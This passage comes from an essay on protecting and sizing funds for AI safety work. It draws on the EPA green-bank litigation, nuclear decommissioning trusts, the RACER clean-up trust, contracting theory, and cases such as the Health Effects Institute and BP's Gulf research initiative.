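The nonprofits argued that their rights came from the statute and the Constitution as well as from their contracts. They said that because Congress had appropriated the money for this programme, an agency could not legally cancel it over a policy disagreement, whatever the contracts said. They also argued that the EPA was taking Congress's constitutional power over federal spending.

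The courts in Washington decide such disputes by asking where the claimed right comes from and what remedy the claimant wants. Chutkan found for the nonprofits on both points. She held that their claims rested on a statute and federal regulations, and that they wanted access to particular money already in their accounts, not compensation for losing it. She also worried that if the EPA was right, the government could escape judicial review by putting its duties into a contract.

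Two of the three judges who first heard the appeal disagreed, holding that claims of arbitrary grant termination are "essentially contractual" (quoted in Associated Press, *EPA should not have been blocked from terminating green bank funds*, 2025). Their view had some support from the Supreme Court, which had sided with the government at an early stage in two other grant disputes that year, over education and medical research.

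Congress complicated the case in July 2025 by repealing the section of the 2022 act that had created the fund and cancelling the "unobligated balances", meaning money the EPA had not yet committed. The nonprofits took this to mean that Congress had chosen to leave the committed money alone. The government replied that nobody can violate a repealed statute.

### The rulings

Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* record how the case moved back and forth.

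| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | District court | Blocks the terminations for the time being and bars Citibank from moving the money to anyone but the account holders |
| 15 April 2025 | District court | Issues a preliminary injunction that blocks the terminations and requires Citibank to pay out |
| 16 April 2025 | D.C. Circuit, three judges | Suspends part of the injunction, including the duty to pay out |
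| 2 September 2025 | D.C. Circuit, three judges | Throws out the injunction by two votes to one |
| 17 December 2025 | D.C. Circuit, full court | Cancels the September judgment and agrees to rehear the case |
| 4 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, full court | Upholds the injunction, by six votes to four on the terminations and by a tie on the rest |

In the August ruling, *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (2026), six D.C. Circuit judges held that the EPA had probably violated the 2022 act by trying to cancel the grants and claw back money "based solely on a policy disagreement". Chief Judge Srinivasan would have agreed with them if Congress had not repealed the section. So seven of the ten judges apparently thought the terminations would have been unlawful under the original act.

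The judges split five to five on the effect of the repeal. Half thought the statute still limited what the EPA could do with these grants in future, and half thought only the contracts did. They also divided equally on whether any of the remaining grounds, including the constitutional arguments, could support the injunction. A tie leaves the lower court's order standing but sets no precedent for later disputes between funders and custodians.

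Judge Millett, one of the six, noted that Congress had also cancelled the EPA's budget for administering the grants. She doubted that a court could make the agency spend other money on running the programme, and she would have kept the funds where they were while the district court decided what should happen to them.

On 2 November 2026, the EPA and Citibank each asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Climate Litigation Database, *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A*). The appeals court had ordered its stay to continue until the Supreme Court disposed of the matter. Johansson reported that by 3 December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case, and the money was still frozen. If they decline, the nonprofits could regain access to the money, according to *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* (Phillis, 2026). If they accept, Columbia Law School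 sees good reason to expect the government to win on which court has jurisdiction.

The freeze had one small exception. In October the appeals court confirmed that its stay didn't cover money that the Coalition for Green Capital, one of the nonprofits, had withdrawn before the stay began.

For the others, the delay has done much of the damage that losing the case would have. Climate United and another recipient, Power Forward Communities, laid off most of their staff, according to Energy Central's *Billions in Climate Grants, Frozen for a Year, Are Back in Court*, a summary of New York Times reporting. The Justice Climate Fund asked the EPA to close its $940 million award. About 22 months after the freeze began, the government hasn't recovered the money, but it has largely stopped the programme.

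### The opposite worry

A pool can also be too well protected from elected politicians. In the late 1990s Canada's federal government began setting up foundations and paying them years in advance to fund things such as scholarships and research equipment. Sheila Fraser, the Auditor General, examined these arrangements in April 2002 in a chapter called *Placing the Public's Money Beyond Parliament's Reach*. By then nine foundations had received about 7 billion Canadian dollars and still held most of it in bank accounts and investments.

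Fraser complained that Parliament had no good way of finding out whether the foundations had squandered the money, because it received too little information about results. Ministers had few means of stepping in if a foundation strayed from its purpose or if circumstances changed. Her office couldn't audit most of the foundations, and their private auditors mainly checked the accounts, which doesn't show whether the spending did any good. She recommended that her office become the auditor of nearly all the foundations.

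She was also uneasy about the accounting. The government recorded each transfer as spending straight away, though the money might not reach a student or a laboratory for years. That made a foundation a convenient place to put a budget surplus.

The government replied that the distance from ministers was deliberate. It argued that experts would choose better projects than politicians, and that researchers could plan properly if the money was already there. The foundations also published annual reports and audited accounts. But in its 2003 budget, the government promised tighter terms, including more reporting to Parliament and a way to recover unspent money from a foundation that closed. Parliament changed the law in 2005 so that the Auditor General could examine the largest foundations. A later Auditor General found serious conflicts of interest at Sustainable Development Technology Canada,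 one of the original nine.

The Trump administration can make a similar democratic argument, because voters had elected a president who opposed the climate programme, and it is reasonable to ask why $20 billion should stay outside his control. But an elected Congress had appropriated the money, and when a later Congress repealed the programme, it expressly cancelled only the funds the EPA hadn't yet committed. The democratic argument is therefore stronger for letting a legislature take back a pool by explicit vote than for letting an agency do so by letter.

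A company can copy this distinction, for example by letting the full board reclaim part of a safety pool after a public vote and a year's notice, but giving the chief executive no such power. The pool would be less secure than one in an irrevocable trust, but the company couldn't quietly take it back after a bad month.

### What each protection costs

Private funders should not take too much comfort from the nonprofits' partial success. The argument that persuaded six judges rested on an act of Congress, and a company's pledge has no statute behind it. If the company cancelled a grant, the recipient would normally have only its contract to rely on, and a court might well award damages instead of ordering the company to continue. This is a good reason to use a trust for a private pool, since courts routinely enforce a trust's purpose.

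The limits on termination were probably the most useful clause in the climate grants. They required evidence of wrongdoing or failure, so the EPA could not easily claim that the contracts allowed what it did. But the same limits would bind a funder with a good reason to change course. If a company commits $200 million over five years to one method of testing AI models, and researchers show in the second year that the method doesn't work, a strict clause could keep money going to that method for three more years. The contract could instead let the funder redirect, after a fixed notice period, any money the custodian hasn't yet promised to anyone. The fund would be less protected, but researchers who already have grants would keep them.

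The freeze was easy mainly because Citibank owed a duty of loyalty to the government, which gave it little reason to resist the government's requests. The clause excusing the bank from checking instructions removed most of its remaining reason to do so. The remedy is a trustee whose duty is to the purpose of the pool, under terms by which no other agreement overrides that duty.

An independent trustee makes fraud harder to stop. If a custodian's finance director is sending money to a cousin, the funder wants the account frozen that afternoon, without waiting for a hearing. One compromise is to let the funder freeze payments for 14 days, after which they resume unless a court or an arbitrator extends the freeze. This would quickly cut off a dishonest custodian but delay an honest one's payments by only two weeks. The nonprofits' account agreements had no such time limit, or at least none that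 helped them.

Paying early protects the pool but weakens oversight. Five of the judges thought the repeal probably didn't affect the nonprofits' money, because the EPA had already committed it and paid it into their accounts. A grant that depended on a new appropriation each year would have been much easier to stop. But payment years in advance troubled Fraser, because a legislature that has already paid has little left to bargain with.

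Administration needs its own money, as Judge Millett's opinion suggests. If the funder must approve budgets or process reports before the custodian can spend, the funder can stall the arrangement by closing the office that does this work. The terms can instead fund supervision from the pool. That leaves less money for the task, and an overseer paid from the pool may be reluctant to recommend closing the pool.

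A custodian also needs enough money to keep operating until it can win in court. Chutkan noted that the nonprofits had no other committed sources of funding, and a right to the money was of limited use to organisations that couldn't pay their staff. The terms could let a custodian keep a year's running costs in a separate account that the funder can't freeze. If the custodian costs $10 million a year to run, the funder couldn't recover that $10 million even if the custodian turned out to be corrupt. That risk seems worth taking to protect a pool of $500 million, but not one of $20 million. Even with this protection, a year's reserve would have run out while the climate grants were still frozen.

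Outside audit weakens the custodian's control of the pool less than any of these concessions. An auditor who can inspect everything and publish the results, but can't freeze an account or cancel a grant, makes the custodian much more accountable while hardly reducing its control. The main risk is that a hostile funder will use a critical report as a pretext to take money back. The terms can reduce that risk by letting the custodian publish its reply alongside the report and by requiring a court to approve any withdrawal based on the auditor's findings.

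## Matching the fund to the cost of the task

A pool can have a secure legal form and still be too small. A custodian that only makes grants can then make fewer of them, but one with a duty to finish a task, such as demolishing a reactor, can't reduce the work to fit the money.

### The adequacy condition

A pool is adequate if it is at least as large as the sum of each year's expected cost, after discounting each cost for what the money will earn before the custodian spends it:

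F ≥ C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here F is the starting pool, C₁ is the first year's cost in today's prices, n is the number of years, and r is the expected *real return*, the return after inflation.

Suppose a job costs $100 million a year for eight years, each bill falls due at the end of the year, and the pool earns 2 percent above inflation. The first bill requires about $98 million at the start, while the eighth requires only about $85 million because that money has eight years to grow. The pool needs about $733 million at the start to cover all eight bills. If every bill turns out 20 percent higher, the pool is about $147 million short.

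The custodian could wait for the pool to grow, but this works only if the cost of the job rises more slowly than the pool. At 2 percent a year, $733 million takes a little over nine years to grow by 20 percent. Entergy planned to rely on such growth over several decades at Vermont Yankee. If the cost outpaces inflation by 2 percent a year, a pool with a real return of 2 percent never catches up.

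This is a real danger in nuclear clean-up. Holtec Decommissioning International's *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding for Reactors* (2026) indexes the cost of labour in the Northeast at 3.8 times its 1986 level, and the cost of burying low-level radioactive waste at roughly 12 times.

The assumed return matters more for long jobs. With no real return, the eight-year job needs $800 million, only 9 percent more than before. For a job that never ends, the condition becomes F ≥ C/r, so a job costing $100 million a year needs a fund of $5 billion at a 2 percent return and $10 billion at 1 percent.

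Even if overruns are no more likely than savings, a pool that exactly covers the expected cost will fall short about half the time, so funders add a contingency.

### Reactors transferred with their funds

Before the Vermont Yankee sale, American owners were already transferring closed reactors to specialist companies, along with their licences and clean-up funds. In 2010 Exelon transferred its two-reactor Zion plant, north of Chicago, to a subsidiary of the waste company EnergySolutions. The NRC announced that the application covered the licence, the management of the site and the trust fund.

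Exelon had planned to begin dismantling in November 2013, so the transfer brought the start forward by only about three years. World Nuclear News' *Licence transfer for Zion decommissioning* described a ten-year programme, but the work took about thirteen years. According to World Nuclear News' *Former US reactor site released for unrestricted use*, the NRC released most of the site for unrestricted use in November 2023. The contractor wasn't responsible for all of the delay. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Adds Another Year to Zion License Transfer Agreement* (2021), the NRC extended the deadline for handing the plant back for the third time, partly to give its own staff more time to clear the land for release.

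EnergySolutions owned Zion only while it worked there. Exelon kept ownership of the spent fuel, and the licence had to return to Exelon or a successor once the work was complete. The NRC said Constellation, Exelon's successor at the site, would guard the fuel and could use the rest of the land for any purpose. EnergySolutions therefore had a job with a definite end and didn't have to guess when the federal government would collect the fuel. NorthStar, by contrast, took on Vermont Yankee's fuel as well.

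EnergySolutions also sent Zion's low-level waste to its own site in Utah. This was probably a considerable advantage, given how quickly burial costs have risen.

### The federal funding tests

While a plant is running, its fund must meet a minimum that the NRC calculates from the reactor's type and size. The agency updates this minimum with a formula that weights labour at 65 percent, energy at 13 percent and waste burial at 22 percent.

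After a plant closes, the owner estimates the cost of decommissioning that site and reports to the NRC every year. If the fund won't cover the remaining cost, assuming it grows at no more than 2 percent a year above inflation, the owner must provide extra security, such as a guarantee.

The running-plant minimum covers only the radiological work. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, the formula gives $659 million. Holtec, the nuclear company that took over the plant in 2019, has spent $463 million on radiological work there and expects to spend another $194 million, or $657 million in total, which is very close to the formula's figure. Spent fuel and site restoration bring the full cost to close to $1.3 billion. These totals mix past and present prices. A fund can meet a minimum of this kind and still cover only half of the custodian's costs.

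Holtec Decommissioning International reported these figures for its reactors, in millions of dollars at 2025 prices:

| Reactor | Fund at end of 2025 | Estimated remaining cost | Projected surplus | Last year of the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 336 | 237 | 81 | 2035 |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | 466 | 488 | 125 | 2063 |
| Indian Point 1, New York | 643 | 628 | 230 | 2063 |
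| Indian Point 2, New York | 498 | 556 | 50 | 2063 |
| Indian Point 3, New York | 421 | 520 | 5 | 2063 |
| Palisades, Michigan | 612 | 651 | 713 | 2070 |

Holtec concluded that all six funds met the NRC's requirements. But four of them hold less than the remaining cost and pass only because Holtec assumes they will grow. If they earned nothing above inflation, all four would run out, and Indian Point 3's would be about $102 million short.

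Palisades has the largest projected surplus because Holtec doesn't plan to spend anything from its fund until 2054. Indian Point 3 has almost no margin. Its projected surplus of $5 million in the 2060s is worth about $2.4 million today, and in 2025 Holtec spent $68 million on that reactor against an estimate of $35 million. Part of the difference came from doing some work early, which needn't raise the total. But Holtec also cited demand for labour, supplies and higher utility costs, which may well recur.

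### Delays, spent fuel and the states' objections

Holtec's schedules have slipped since it took over. It has moved the planned release of most of the Pilgrim site from 2027 to 2035, most of Indian Point from 2033 to 2041, and most of Oyster Creek from 2025 to 2029. The planned dates for ending the licences have hardly changed, mainly because they depend on when the government takes the fuel.

Delay gives the funds more time to grow. At Pilgrim, Holtec expects to spend about $17 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and to resume heavier work in 2032. Whatever the reason for this pause, it helps the fund pass the adequacy test.

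The NRC gave Holtec exemptions that let it use the funds for managing spent fuel and restoring land as well as for radiological work. By the end of 2025, spent fuel had accounted for about 39 percent of the $2.9 billion Holtec had spent at Oyster Creek, Pilgrim and Indian Point. The federal government is liable for much of the fuel cost because it failed to collect the fuel. If a custodian can recover a cost already paid from the pool, the terms should specify whether the money goes back into the pool.

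In *New York v. NRC*, the State of New York challenged both the Indian Point transfer and the exemption for the plant's funds. Opponents of the transfer had argued before the NRC that Holtec's cost estimates rested on untenable assumptions and that overruns could drain the funds. They also argued that Holtec's corporate structure left it with few assets or revenues of its own to fall back on.

In a 2021 settlement with New York, Holtec agreed to keep at least $400 million in the Indian Point funds for ten years, and to have at least $360 million left when it releases most of the site. Massachusetts had also required minimum balances in its 2020 settlement over Pilgrim. These minimums protect the later stages of the work but may slow the earlier ones. On Holtec's latest projection, the three Indian Point funds will hold about $369 million at the end of 2041, the year in which it now plans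 the release. That is about $9 million above the minimum, so Holtec would have little room to spend faster.

### Improper spending

The NRC has found that Holtec spent small sums of clean-up money on other things. At Pilgrim the amount was $84,000, according to The Boston Globe's *Federal regulators issue citation to company behind the Pilgrim nuclear facility* (2024). The agency also cited the company over its plants in New York and New Jersey. At Palisades it found $57,000 of improper spending out of $143 million (about 0.04 percent), according to Michigan Public (2025), but didn't issue a citation because it considered the matter of "low safety significance".

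Holtec said the payments were charitable contributions and that it had restored the money with interest. At Indian Point, the NRC also found spending on lobbying state lawmakers, according to Zambito, a reporter for the Gannett newspapers. The Plymouth Independent reported that the Plymouth Area Chamber of Commerce welcomed the money from Pilgrim, so local popularity is a poor test of whether a custodian is following its terms.

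Critics think the real figure is much larger than $57,000. After Palisades closed in 2022, Holtec decided to restart it. Opponents petitioned the NRC, alleging that the company was using the demolition fund to keep the plant ready to run. One of them, Kevin Kamps, said the $57,000 was possibly the "tip of the iceberg" but offered no proof, according to WMUK's *An NRC report finds Holtec misused decommissioning funds at Palisades* (2024). Holtec reported no spending from the fund for 2025, and the plant returned to operating status that August.

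The NRC's inspector general found that the agency could better monitor how companies use the funds and could put procedures in writing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025). The inspector general also praised the agency's practices for restarts, such as a licence condition on how the plant may use its fund. Few people drafting the terms of a demolition fund would expect the owner to restart the reactor. The terms for any long-lived pool should specify what happens to the money if the task is cancelled.

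### Clean-up after a bankruptcy

An *environmental response trust* holds polluted land and the money to clean it up after the owner goes bankrupt. Usually nobody is left to pay if the cleanup costs more than estimated, so the first estimate matters even more than it does for a reactor.

General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. A new company took over the car business, and the old one, renamed Motors Liquidation Company, kept many of the polluted sites. According to EPA's *Building an Environmental Response Trust* (2024), a settlement in October 2010 put 89 of those sites, in 14 states, into what became the RACER Trust. The trust received $773 million, nearly $500 million of it for cleaning up the land.

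Because the negotiators didn't know what many of the sites contained, they included a $68 million "cushion fund" that the trust could use for unexpected costs at any property. Although this was only about 14 percent of the clean-up money, a shared reserve can cover much more than separate reserves with the same total.

Suppose the cost of each of the 89 sites typically differs from its estimate by $3 million (one standard deviation). Separate reserves of twice that amount for each site would total $534 million. If the errors are independent, savings at some sites offset overruns at others. The standard deviation of the total is only about $28 million (3 × √89), so a shared reserve of twice that amount would need $57 million.

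One real site, at Massena in New York, initially received $120.8 million, so an error there could have used up the whole cushion. Errors at different sites may also not be independent. The State of Michigan's *RACER Plants 2, 3, 6* describes continuing investigations at three former plants in Lansing, which the state tracks for PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals that regulators paid much less attention to in 2010. A new standard for one chemical can raise costs at many sites at once, and sharing a reserve doesn't protect against that.

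RACER has made clear progress in putting the land back to use. It had completed 98 property transactions by 2025, according to Site Selection's *Investor Watch* (2025). An analysis reported in TNCP News' *RACER Trust a Catalyst for More Than 72,000 Jobs* attributes 72,630 jobs to its work and to redevelopment by buyers. In 2022, the EPA counted 16,879 jobs directly at current and former trust sites. Neither figure measures how clean the land is. The clean-up continues after 15 years. Arcadis' *Semi-Annual Progress Report* (2026) covers work at the Buick City site in Flint in the first half of 2026.

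In a letter to Indiana's environmental agency, RACER Trust (2012) mentioned the annual budget authorization it submitted to the state. It proposed leaving the cost of repairing an underground wall out of that budget unless the repair proved necessary. Submitting a budget each year lets an agency question a cost before the trust incurs it. NorthStar's plan, by contrast, fixed the price of each task in advance.

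### Who keeps the savings

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why it can be dangerous to let a contractor keep its savings. It models a government that can either employ a manager to provide a service or contract it out. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). The contract can't forbid this reduction because nobody could describe it in advance.

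Society does best if the manager keeps cutting costs until one more dollar of effort saves only one dollar after subtracting the damage, when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. A contractor keeps the savings and doesn't pay for the damage, so it cuts too far, until c′(e) = 1. An employee needs the government's permission to make the cut and, in the model, bargains for at most half of the net gain, so the employee stops too early, when ½[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1.

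For example, suppose that effort worth e million dollars saves 4√e million, and that each $1 million of effort does $1 million of damage to quality. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| Who chooses the effort | Effort | Savings | Damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for society | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A contractor that keeps all savings | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
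| An employee who gets half of the net gain | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

The contractor saves the most money, but society gains nothing. If the cuts did no damage, the contractor would produce a net gain of $4 million, compared with only $3 million for the employee.

The full model also includes effort to improve quality. The contractor has to sell an improvement to the government and gets half its value. The employee gets half at most, and less if the government can replace them and still use the idea. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out always lowers costs but may raise or lower quality.

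They think garbage collection and weapons suit contractors. Skimping on garbage collection does little harm, and a government can specify how a weapon must perform. Prisons worry them more, because a contract can't say exactly when a guard may use force. Among three Tennessee prisons, the private one reported 214 injuries in 15 months, while the two public ones reported 21 and 51. Those figures are suggestive at best, since the prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and Tennessee's own evaluation rated all three highly.

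### Testing the argument on the clean-ups

Demolishing a reactor looks more like buying a weapon than running a prison, because the NRC can measure the radiation that remains. It surveyed Zion before releasing the land. A contractor therefore has little room to skimp on the finished result, and on this point the model supports the American practice.

The contractor has more freedom over how and when it does the work. NorthStar had a 2030 deadline and has nearly finished. Federal rules allow up to 60 years after a reactor closes to finish the work, and Holtec has postponed several of its own target dates by years. This is roughly what the model predicts, since a prompt finish is a form of quality that people near the plant value but a loose contract doesn't secure. But NorthStar also had a single, smaller reactor, so the comparison doesn't prove that the deadline explains the difference.

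The charity and lobbying payments don't fit Hart and colleagues' model well, because the model concerns harm that the contract permits, whereas the NRC could cite a rule that Holtec had broken. A custodian that follows every term of its contract can still do more damage than one that misspends $84,000.

RACER resembles the employee in the model, because it answers to public agencies for its budget and has no shareholders who would profit from a surplus. It should therefore have little reason to skimp or to hurry. Fifteen years of work is consistent with this, though the unknown contamination would have slowed any custodian.

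*Private Operation with Public Supervision*, by Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, argues for having private operators run prisons under state-appointed supervisors. Vermont's on-site checks of NorthStar's work reflect a similar idea.

### Writing the surplus and shortfall rules

The terms can also let the custodian keep only part of what it saves. In the example above, a contractor that keeps half of the savings chooses the effort that is best for society. This result depends on the example's numbers, and the right share falls as the possible damage rises. Hart and colleagues exclude such sharing by assuming that outsiders can't verify costs. But Vermont reviews NorthStar's spending every month, so sharing seems practical for at least some tasks.

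If the whole surplus goes back to the funder, the custodian has an incentive to spend the entire pool. A compromise is to move the surplus to other work with the same purpose. The Multistate Trust, another environmental trust, sells cleaned-up or unneeded sites and uses the proceeds to clean others, according to its *Annual Progress Reports*. Its staff can see savings achieve something, but nobody can keep the money for themselves.

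Shortfalls need as much care, because a custodian can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a custodian has $50 million of its own and is considering a demolition method that is equally likely to save $150 million or to cost an extra $200 million. On average, the method loses $25 million. But if the custodian keeps any savings and pays for overruns only until its money runs out, it expects to gain $50 million, while whoever has to finish the job expects to lose $75 million.

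A funder can reduce this danger with the kinds of guarantee, escrow and certification that Vermont required, and by paying in stages.

### Which safety tasks can be finished

All of this is easier when an outsider can tell that the job is done. Safety tasks for AI vary widely in this respect.

| Task | Can an outsider check that it is finished? | How to size the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Build a secure testing laboratory to a written specification | Yes, by inspecting it | Adequacy condition plus a contingency |
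| Compensate people for a defined harm that has already happened | Yes, once the custodian has paid every valid claim | Expected claims plus a contingency |
| Run an agreed set of tests on a named model | Yes, but passing them doesn't prove the model safe | Cost of the tests, with money for follow-up |
| Monitor models in use for dangerous behaviour | No, the work continues as long as people use them | An endowment, or a reserve that someone refills |
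| Find out how to make much more capable systems do what people intend | No, experts may disagree for years about whether a method works | A chosen amount over a chosen period |

A custodian building a laboratory could reasonably keep part of what it saves. The same rule would be risky for testing models. If a custodian receives a fixed price for 50 tests, it can save money by choosing easy ones or by not pursuing an odd result, and the tests it neglects may be the ones that matter. For research, the funder should probably require the custodian to spend all savings on more research.

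Open-ended monitoring resembles looking after spent nuclear fuel. At Big Rock Point in Michigan, where only the fuel remains to be guarded after the reactor's demolition, Holtec keeps a fund equal to one year's cost of that work, about $3.9 million. Holtec's parent company has agreed to keep refilling the fund. An endowment for the same work would need about $195 million at a real return of 2 percent. The refillable fund is far cheaper to set up, but it is only as reliable as the parent company. An AI company that might run out of money or change its mind would be a poor choice to refill such a fund, so a funder worried about either risk should put in more at the start.

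Nobody knows how much research into controlling more capable systems will cost or how many years it will take, so the adequacy condition can't be used to determine how much money is enough. It can still be used to calculate how long a fund can support a given level of research. At a real return of 2 percent, $733 million pays for $100 million of research a year for eight years. The custodian can honestly promise to do the research and publish the results, but it shouldn't promise to solve the problem.

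## Choosing the custodian and limiting the funders' influence

Readers can't verify safety research with a simple measurement, so they have to trust the people who produced it. They have reason to be wary when a company funded the research on its own product.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California, San Francisco, examined 106 review articles on the health effects of secondhand smoke. Thirty-nine concluded that it did no harm, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. Some of these authors may have held that view before anyone paid them. If so, the industry shaped the literature by choosing whom to support, which a funder can do even when every researcher is sincere.

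One way to limit funders' influence is to refuse industry money. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, proposed that charitable foundations pay for such a body and start it immediately. They estimated that American private foundations had given more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it (roughly $17 million a year) for governance and policy. The industry has far more to give, and arguably should pay for studying the risks it creates.

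### Six points at which a funder can steer

If an AI company pays a charity to find out whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, the company could influence the answer in six ways.

1. It can appoint the board, and choose directors who already think the worry is overblown.
2. It can set the agenda, and ask how chatbots help shy people practise conversation. That is a reasonable question, but it isn't the one people are worried about.
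3. It can select the projects, and pass over the proposal most likely to find harm.
4. It can grant access to data or models on its own terms, for example by supplying conversations only from people who joined last month.
5. It can control publication, and hold back a bad result until after the next product launch.
6. It can decide whether to renew the money, which gives the charity's staff a reason to think about next year's budget while they write this year's findings.

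Anyone who has the contract can easily spot a clause that lets the company veto a paper. Influence through appointments and renewal is harder to police because it doesn't require anyone to give an order.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI developers let outside assessors see non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public. The developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessments and the publication of the results.

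### Vehicle makers and air pollution

The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. The industry and the EPA were on poor terms, and each produced science to defend its own position, according to Greenbaum (2022) in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. In 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that both would fund. Greenbaum was its president.

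The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), so neither side can choose it alone. The board appoints two expert committees without consulting the sponsors. One selects studies by open competition and the other reviews the finished work, so the people who selected a study don't review it. Sponsors can suggest research questions when HEI writes its five-year plan, but they have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies.

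HEI has access to all the data behind each study. It publishes every result, positive or negative, with the review committee's commentary. It takes no position on policy, because its board fears that later results would look like a defence of its earlier recommendations. The drawback is that the people who know the evidence best don't say what to do about it.

The hardest test of the design came from research that HEI hadn't funded. In 1993 a Harvard team that had followed adults in six American cities reported that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A much larger study using American Cancer Society data also linked pollution to higher death rates. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the two studies formed the scientific basis for the 1997 air pollution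 standards, and lawmakers and industry groups questioned the studies' reliability. Critics wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

The EPA, the industry and Congress all asked for a reanalysis. Both teams opened their data to analysts chosen by HEI and led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The analysts checked the data against the original records and repeated the calculations, getting 28 percent where Harvard had found 26 percent. They then tried other statistical models and added factors the original teams had left out.

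The main finding held up. HEI also published the results that complicated it: the effect was stronger among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide was also linked to deaths.

Vehicle makers helped pay for a report, published in 2000, that strengthened the case for regulating pollution. The custodian had produced a finding that some of its funders didn't want, and it had kept the participants' records private. A reanalysis can't fix a weakness in how the original researchers gathered their data, and this one didn't end the political argument. In 2018 the EPA itself proposed limiting its use of studies whose underlying data weren't public.

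The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has funded more than 390 research projects, and its later findings don't all favour one side. One of its studies exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found no clear harm to their hearts. HEI also paid three teams to study low levels of pollution among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. They found links to deaths even at levels below the legal limits of the time.

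Six years after HEI began, Congress had its auditor, the GAO, examine the institute's structure, credibility and cost in *Air Quality Standards* (1986). HEI has since extended its model to oil and gas drilling through HEI Energy, whose *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton alongside the EPA.

### What happens when one of two funders cuts back

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding as typically balanced between the EPA and the world's vehicle makers, but the EPA's contribution has shrunk. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The current grant, which runs from September 2025 to August 2030, is $15 million, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal award records. That is 40 percent less, even before inflation. Spending in a given year can be lower still. ProcurementExpress'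 *Audit 379806* (2026) shows that HEI spent $1.9 million of federal money in the year to June 2025.

Suppose the vehicle makers had matched the earlier grant with $25 million. If they now match the smaller grant, the five-year total falls from $50 million to $30 million. If they keep paying $25 million, they provide over 60 percent of the money, and HEI loses the balanced funding that makes it credible. Either funder can therefore weaken the institute without interfering in its studies.

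The EPA's earlier grant came from its research office, while the new one comes from its Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the pollution rules. HigherGov's record files the new grant partly under an agency goal of protecting American car industry jobs, though that may be only a label on a form. According to the record, the same committees choose studies by competition, and 20 to 40 studies are expected over the five years.

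### BP and the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The next month BP, which was responsible for the well, promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill's effects.

BP first named its own scientific panel. The White House then pressed the company to involve the Gulf states, and in March 2011 BP signed an agreement with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five US Gulf states. The resulting Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative had a board of 20 scientists, and BP and the Alliance each appointed half. Rita Colwell, a former head of the US National Science Foundation, chaired the board. The negotiations slowed the main programme when scientists wanted to measure fresh oil, although BP released some early grants to institutions in the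 region.

The agreement set out five broad themes, and the board chose projects within them by competition, with reviews from outside scientists. Researchers didn't need BP's permission to publish, and they had to put their data in a public archive. By the time the programme ended in 2020, they had produced more than 1,500 peer-reviewed papers.

Some of the results were awkward for BP. Responders had used about 1.8 million gallons of chemical dispersant to break up the oil, partly so that microbes could digest it faster. In 2015 a team funded by the initiative reported that dispersant could suppress some oil-digesting microbes. Scientists at ExxonMobil disputed the finding in a published rebuttal. BP's money had paid for the research, but BP couldn't stop its publication.

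Because the total was fixed at the start, the board didn't have to please BP to keep operating into a fourth or fifth year. BP also had unusual reasons to behave well, since the federal government was suing it and the public was watching. A company that pays for research before anything has gone wrong is under less pressure.

Good terms for a pool don't limit how its funder treats scientists elsewhere, and BP dealt with them quite differently outside the initiative. In 2010 the press reported that it was offering researchers consulting contracts that restricted them from publishing for up to three years. In 2012 it used a court order to obtain more than 3,000 emails from two scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had helped to estimate the flow of oil.

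### Philip Morris and the smoke-free foundation

In September 2017 the cigarette company Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in all, to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its president was Derek Yach, who had earlier led work at the World Health Organization on the global tobacco control treaty.

Yach had a serious case for accepting the money. Tobacco was killing more than seven million people a year, and about a billion people still smoked. Most of the harm comes from burning tobacco, so helping smokers switch to something less dangerous could save many lives. Few others were offering money on this scale to find out how to do that. He said that the foundation's bylaws kept the company out of its decisions, and that the foundation would own its data and publish freely. The foundation paid for work that other funders had neglected,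 such as studying smoking among indigenous peoples and helping tobacco farmers in Malawi grow other crops. On this view, refusing the money would have protected researchers' reputations at the expense of smokers.

The WHO advised governments not to work with the foundation, and in January 2018 the heads of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would refuse its money. Past experience supported their position. From the 1950s, the big American cigarette companies funded what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which presented itself as independent while helping the companies cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

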